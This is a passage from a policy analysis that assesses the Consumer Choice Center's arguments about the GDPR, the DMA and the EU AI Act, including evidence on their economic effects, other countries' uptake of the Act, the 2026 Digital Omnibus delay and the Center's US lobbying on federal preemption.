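575 million hours ÷ 450 million people ≈ 1.28 hours, or 77 minutes

That is less than 13 seconds a day. If a banner takes five seconds to close, the figure implies two or three banners a day for every person in the EU, including small children. This is plausible for regular internet users, but it is not a measurement. A version of Legiscope's *Cookie Banner Fatigue* online in 2026 no longer gives the figure and says that nobody can infer a reliable EU-wide total without measuring how often people see banners and how long they spend on them.

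Markevičiūtė later criticised a similar calculation, the Commission's estimate that a plan to let people set their cookie preferences once, in the browser, would save €4.98 billion a year in productivity. In *The EU's plan to tackle 'cookie fatigue'*, Markevičiūtė (2026) called this "slightly inflated" because it multiplied website visits by the seconds spent clicking. Her article first appeared on EU Tech Loop, a project of the Center.

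Fernandes and Panzaru also blamed the wrong law for much of the problem. The requirement behind the banners comes from the ePrivacy Directive, which they did not mention. Klonick traces its development:

1. In 2002 the directive required websites to tell users about cookies, the small files that sites store in a browser, and let them refuse.
2. In 2009 the EU changed this to a requirement for consent. National regulators later interpreted it as consent given beforehand.
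3. Websites began to show banners, many of which treated continued browsing as agreement.
4. From 2018 the GDPR required a clear action, such as clicking "Accept", and threatened much larger fines.

The GDPR therefore made cookie banners more demanding and more common, but repealing it would not remove the need for consent. BEUC's *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* (2025) explains that the ePrivacy rule takes precedence over the GDPR's more flexible grounds for using data. Markevičiūtė's preferred solution is clearer guidance on when companies can rely on their "legitimate interest" under the GDPR, but under the existing rules, that guidance could not replace consent for most advertising cookies.

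The Center's dislike of cookie banners has academic support. Klonick wants to abolish them because people click without reading and because companies now track users in ways that have little to do with cookies. But Klonick objects that banners have taken the place of stronger privacy protection, whereas Fernandes and Panzaru wanted lighter rules.

Even if the estimate of lost time is accurate, spending 13 seconds a day closing banners does not make it harder for a European company to train an AI model. Fernandes and Panzaru also mentioned "restrictions on data usage", which could matter far more, but did not examine how these restrictions affect AI developers.

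Besides risk-based rules, Fernandes and Panzaru recommended regular reviews and trials of new technology under open market conditions. They objected that EU sandboxes were limited to small projects in particular sectors. They called for a broader system in which governments learn from such trials. This fits Markevičiūtė's earlier complaint about "controlled innovation".

### Evidence on the GDPR's effects

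Economists have found better reasons to criticise the GDPR than cookie banners. Johnson (2022) reviewed the research in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* and concluded that most of it showed harm to companies. Using the United States as their main comparison, one group of researchers found that the number of venture-capital deals for EU technology companies fell by 26% after the GDPR took effect. Another study found no clear effect on profit margins across all companies, but a fall of 1.9% in sectors that rely heavily on data.

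The evidence on competition supports the Center most clearly. Several studies in Johnson's review found that the GDPR hurt small companies more than large ones. When websites cut the number of outside firms they shared data with, they tended to keep the biggest ones, so the market became more concentrated. But the number of outside firms returned to its earlier level within months, perhaps because regulators were slow to enforce the rules.

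The GDPR's effects on innovation are less certain. AI start-ups told researchers that it had led them to create new positions, move resources and delete data. But CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a review by France's data protection authority, cites research on AI patents as a sign that the net effect may be statistically insignificant. The GDPR may have discouraged some uses of data while encouraging work on technology that protects privacy. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in judging it favourably, but it accepts that large companies find compliance easier.

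All these estimates are difficult to make because researchers struggle to find a comparison group that the GDPR didn't affect. The law applied across the EU at once and also affected companies elsewhere. Many studies cover online advertising, where the law should have an unusually large effect. CNIL warns against applying their results to the whole economy.

Researchers also know much more about the GDPR's costs to companies than about its benefits to consumers. In one survey before the law took effect, Polish students valued four of its rights at a combined €6.50 per person per month. Annual surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 found no increase in their sense of control over their data. Neither group of students represents Europeans in general. The Center can fairly cite the GDPR as a warning that the AI Act could burden small firms, but the research does not establish that the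 GDPR left consumers worse off overall.

### Evidence on the DMA's effects

Bauer and Pandya's study offers the most direct test of the Center's claim that the DMA has made services worse. In July 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 3,500 adults online, 500 in each of seven countries: Slovakia, Czechia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Latvia and Lithuania. Among the results:

- 39% said they needed more steps for tasks that had been simpler before.
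- About a third found their digital services less seamless and more confusing.
- 55% preferred stronger rules and transparency even if new features arrived later.
- About 80% were unfamiliar with the DMA.
- Around half used no alternative to Google's services.

Bauer and Pandya concluded that the EU should ideally repeal the DMA and return to case-by-case enforcement. ECIPE produced the paper with support from "industry partners" and says they had no influence over the findings. The paper's summary does not name the partners.

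The survey shows real frustration, but it cannot establish that the DMA caused it, because there was no earlier round for comparison, there were no respondents outside the EU, and most participants knew little about the law. The statement about needing "more steps" was also worded in a way that encouraged people to agree that things had become worse. Opinions on specific changes were more favourable. Of those who had noticed that Apple now allowed apps from outside its store, roughly 55% viewed the change positively and just over 10% had concerns or disagreed.

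Some of the results weaken the Center's case. Most respondents had not noticed that delayed products, such as Apple's AI tools and Meta's social network Threads, were missing, and did not feel an immediate loss. More respondents accepted slower features in return for stronger rules than reported having to take extra steps. Bauer and Pandya also attributed people's continued use of Google and Facebook partly to habit and the difficulty of leaving a network their friends use. If they are right, a service's popularity is a poor measure of user satisfaction.

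BEUC views the DMA's early record much more favourably. It points out that iPhone owners can now choose their default browser and other apps, and can make contactless payments without Apple Pay. PayPal in Germany and Vipps in Scandinavia have started offering such payments. In November 2025, BEUC still considered it "far too early" for a meaningful verdict because it believed that gatekeepers were not complying fully. BEUC, whose work the EU co-funds, lists new options but does not show how many people use them or whether prices have fallen.

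The European Commission assessed its own law favorably in *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026). European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, replied in *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026) that weak enforcement was letting the largest companies keep their dominance. The Center and EDRi both see little change in the market, but the Center wants less regulation and EDRi wants stricter enforcement.

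BEUC and the Center also disagree about how to interpret people's choices. In each country surveyed for ECIPE, between 60% and 69% of respondents accepted data collection in return for free services, and very few would pay to avoid personalised advertising. The Center could take this as evidence that people prefer the existing bargain. BEUC argues that nobody chooses freely when a dominant platform offers only payment or tracking. It therefore sees the GDPR and the DMA as complementary, because the GDPR defines valid consent and the DMA requires gatekeepers to obtain it before combining data from different services. Trials with different designs and prices would help settle the disagreement. BEUC says gatekeepers have either not tested their new choice screens and consent forms on users or not shared the results.

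## Did the Center's predictions come true, and did it influence the law?

The Center was mostly right that other countries would not copy the AI Act, although South Korea passed its own risk-based law within a year. Its other prediction, that the Act would stifle innovation, is still hard to test because the heaviest duties did not yet apply in December 2026. The EU has postponed those duties and simplified others, but there is no sign that the Center influenced these changes.

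### Is a global standard a fair test?

In the Consumer Choice Center's February 2024 statement, Markevičiūtė said that the Act would be "considered a success only if it becomes a global standard". The law has different aims. It rests on the treaty article that lets the EU improve its single market, and the European Union describes its purpose as promoting trustworthy AI, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. The Act could achieve these aims even if no other country copied it. For example, it could protect a job applicant in Lyon from a biased screening tool whether or not Japan adopted the same rules.

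The Center's test reflects an ambition within the EU itself. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written while the Act was still a proposal, reports that some EU policymakers considered a worldwide standard a critical goal. When the Council adopted the law in May 2024, it announced that the Act could "set a global standard", as Crum recounts in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025). It is reasonable to hold politicians to their own ambitions, but this ambition alone is a poor measure of the law.

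Wide copying of the Act could do harm. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) argued that the Act is modeled on product-safety law and that this model is too limited to protect fundamental rights. If they are right, countries that copied the Act would also copy that weakness.

The hope of a global standard came from the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Governments may copy an EU law, as Brazil and California drew on the GDPR. Companies may also apply EU rules worldwide, as Apple and Google did with the GDPR, because a separate European version of a product would cost more. This happens only if they can't easily leave the European market or sell a different version there. The Center's statement dealt only with governments.

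Crum doubted that the AI Act would repeat the GDPR's success. Privacy law built on long-established rights, whereas AI's risks are uncertain and much of the Act is open-ended. Crum expected that regulators would watch one another and borrow selectively, and that the EU would be one influence among several.

### Which countries followed the EU?

Ossowski backed up the prediction with claims about particular countries. Most have held up reasonably well:

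| Country | Ossowski's claim in February 2024 | Position in December 2026 | Borrows from the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Would focus on the G7's Hiroshima process instead | A binding AI law since January 2026 | Partly |
| United Kingdom | Feared that binding rules could stifle innovation | Guidance by sector, no general AI law | No |
| Singapore | Shared this fear | Flexible guidance, no general AI law | No |
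| China | Had not finished its AI law and would be lenient | Still no general AI law | No |
| United States | Less restrictive, relying on federal agencies | No general federal law, but some state laws | Colorado's law has a similar approach |

The Center's predictions were most clearly wrong about South Korea. The Hiroshima process produced voluntary principles, but in December 2024 South Korea passed its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law as following the EU and Colorado in a wider turn towards risk-based rules. The law requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and nuclear safety, labels on AI-generated content, and safety measures for the most advanced models.

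The Korean law is much lighter than the EU's. Developers of high-impact systems must file a risk review with the science ministry but need no outside audit, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis survey *Burying the Brussels Effect AI Act Inspires Few Copycats*. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about €21,000, while the EU's can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. The ministry promised "minimum regulation" and is generally deferring fines for at least a year, the US International Trade Administration reports. Start-ups still complained that the law was vague and feared the cost of compliance, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). Ossowski was wrong about whether South Korea would legislate, but closer to the truth about how strict the law would be.

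The countries that have followed the Act most closely are ones the Center did not mention. CEPA lists Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the EU's, and Norway, which is incorporating the Act into its own legislation. In late 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a bill with risk tiers, after industry had weakened some of its high-risk rules. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* describes Chile as another country imitating the Act. Japan, by contrast, has preferred voluntary frameworks, and Australia and New Zealand rely mainly on existing laws.

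CEPA attributes the lack of imitation partly to cost, saying that start-ups must pay auditors before they launch anything. That is an exaggeration, because most AI products fall outside the high-risk tier and most high-risk providers can check their own compliance. CEPA's stronger explanations are that the Act is complicated and that the EU finished it before international efforts had settled on a common approach.

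Ossowski was right that China had not finished a general AI law, but this made China's approach sound looser than it was, because binding rules for generative AI had applied there since August 2023. Ossowski also expected competition with other countries to make Beijing lenient. Crum offers some indirect support for this, noting that China seemed less interested in international cooperation on rules after the Chinese model DeepSeek succeeded.

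In the United States, President Trump abandoned Biden's approach to AI safety and told federal agencies to remove barriers to AI. In June 2026 two representatives, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a nationwide framework (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress had not passed a general AI law by December. Colorado had passed a risk-based AI law in 2024, and on 11 August 2026 its attorney general proposed rules to implement it, according to the law firm Proskauer.

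It is harder to tell whether companies are applying the EU's rules worldwide. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* points to growing evidence that technology firms will withhold services from Europe or offer a lesser version there. A company that can do this has less reason to follow EU rules elsewhere. The think tank still believes the EU can exert a strong Brussels effect. Nobody can know yet whether companies will apply the rules for high-risk AI worldwide, because they do not have to follow them even in Europe.

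### Has the Act stifled innovation?

Only part of the Act applied by December 2026. The first bans and the staff training duty had applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Transparency duties followed in August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, the main source of the "extensive compliance lists" that Markevičiūtė objected to, did not yet apply.

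Any effect of those duties so far must therefore come from people anticipating them. A start-up may drop a recruitment tool because it expects heavy costs later, or a customer may wait to see which suppliers comply. The companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed described both kinds of caution. These effects are real, but they also reflect uncertainty about what the rules would require and when they would start.

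Delayed products may also be a sign that the AI Act is holding back innovation, and Meyers thought the Act was at least part of the reason for some delays. But companies face several EU laws at once, and Apple's delayed features, for example, are mainly evidence about the DMA, so they do not prove that the AI Act is holding back innovation.

Researchers disagree about the Act's likely effects. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament's research service, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites scholars who fear that the Act's duties will slow the use of AI. It also cites Väyrynen and colleagues, who see the Act as "guardrails, not barriers" and think it could increase trust and legal clarity. The briefing gives no figures on investment or the number of start-ups, and Ossowski's figures predate the Act.

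A better test would compare European start-ups in high-risk fields, such as recruitment, with those whose products face few duties. Both groups depend on the same economy and many of the same investors. If funding fell only in the first group as the deadlines approached, the Center would have much stronger evidence. The postponement makes this comparison harder, because companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned only that summer that the new dates were final.

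### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

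Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. The law also makes a lasting exception for older systems. If a company first sells a CV-screening tool before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design.

Besides loosening the law, the amendment banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise systems built on a company's own general-purpose model.

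The main argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. These standards set out in detail how companies can meet a legal duty, and without them a company has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means. The European Commission argued in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the new dates would help ensure that companies had the standards before the duties began.

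Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half, €222.75 million, would have come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI. The final law kept a weaker version of that duty, so the actual saving is probably smaller. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

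BEUC objected to both the delay and the lack of an assessment. Its *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued that people would remain exposed to high-risk systems for longer without the promised safeguards. It also blamed the late standards mainly on the same industry groups that wanted more time. BEUC's evidence was an open letter from critics of the delay, which does not establish who was responsible, and companies lacked the standards either way.

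After the May deal, BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) welcomed the decision to keep medical devices and toys within the Act. But it criticised the exemption of machinery, which will get AI rules under its own safety law instead, and the Commission's new power to limit some duties later. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) noted that until December 2027, the delay lets companies use AI in recruitment, lending or insurance without first having to demonstrate its safety. Data-protection law and the Act's existing bans still apply, but they do not replace those checks.

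### Who pressed for the change?

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report on European competitiveness that excessive regulation could hold back European companies. EU leaders took up the issue that October and called for a "simplification revolution" in November, according to the Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (2026). Poland and Cyprus also made simplification a priority when they chaired the Council. Crum also cites pressure to simplify EU law from the Trump administration and from European companies and politicians.

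Industry groups then lobbied on the details. The European AI Forum said in *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) that the proposal included many of the changes it had called for. On 12 March 2026, several business organisations sent a joint letter to Parliament and the Council asking for sector-specific laws to cover AI in products that already had safety rules. The final exemption for machinery partly met this request.

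The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for the same fixed dates that the EU later adopted. Those dates were already the final deadlines in the Commission's proposal, so their adoption does not prove that CCIA secured them. CCIA also did not get everything it wanted. It told Euronews (2025) that the EU should raise the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. It also sought a longer transition for labelling AI-generated content, but lawmakers shortened it.

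There is no sign that the Center influenced either the AI Act or the Omnibus. Its February 2024 statement came almost two months after negotiators had settled the main points of the Act. Niestadt names many groups that took positions on the Omnibus but does not mention the Center, although the list is not exhaustive. No known consultation response, parliamentary hearing or press report links the Center to the amendment. The EU consultation responses that the Consumer Choice Center listed for 2017 to 2020 predate the Act and covered subjects such as climate policy and tax fraud.

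The Center had some access to lawmakers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, said in its *Complaint regarding influencing activities of the Consumer Choice Center* (2023) that the Center provided secretarial support to MEPs4Innovation, an informal group that claimed more than 30 members of the European Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory asked Parliament to investigate the Center's links with those members. The complaint does not mention the AI Act, and access alone does not show that the Center changed anyone's vote.

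The Center's entry in the German Lobbyregister is no firmer evidence. It mentions AI, but the three laws it lists are German ones on data protection, telecommunications and digital services.

### The Center's turn to US policy

Since 2025 the Center has written far more about American AI policy. It wants Congress to set a single federal standard that overrides, or "preempts", many state AI laws. An article on its site described a federal moratorium on state AI rules as "a prudent way to stop bad local rules". When Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, the Center's James Czerniawski praised it in *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*.

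In January 2026 Czerniawski signed a joint letter to Congress, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The letter asked Congress to temporarily override certain state laws while lawmakers worked on a national framework. The signatories in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) also include CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association, so the Center was campaigning alongside technology trade groups.

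The Center has used Europe as a warning to American lawmakers, most directly in its August 2025 letter to Congress. It relies less on Europe when arguing against state laws. When the White House published its framework for AI legislation on 20 March 2026, the Center welcomed it without mentioning the AI Act. It warned instead about New York, California, Colorado and Illinois, which it said had produced nearly a quarter of the more than 1,100 state AI bills introduced in 2025.

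Czerniawski argued that what one large state does "impacts consumers in all 50 states". The Brussels effect works in much the same way, with companies following a large market's rules elsewhere too. The Center has not explained why California would have this power over the United States while the EU lacks it over the world, though one possible reason is that a company may find it harder to make a separate product for one state than for the EU.

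The Center's wish for one national standard also resembles a central argument for the AI Act, which gives companies common rules across the EU instead of a different set in each country. The Center wants lighter rules, so it objects more to the Act's content than to a common standard.

Its American campaign has had limited success so far. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) explains that the White House framework did not change the law, and companies still had to plan for state rules. Jung, of the technology think tank TechFreedom, argued that overriding those rules would require a bipartisan compromise. Congress had not passed one by December 2026.
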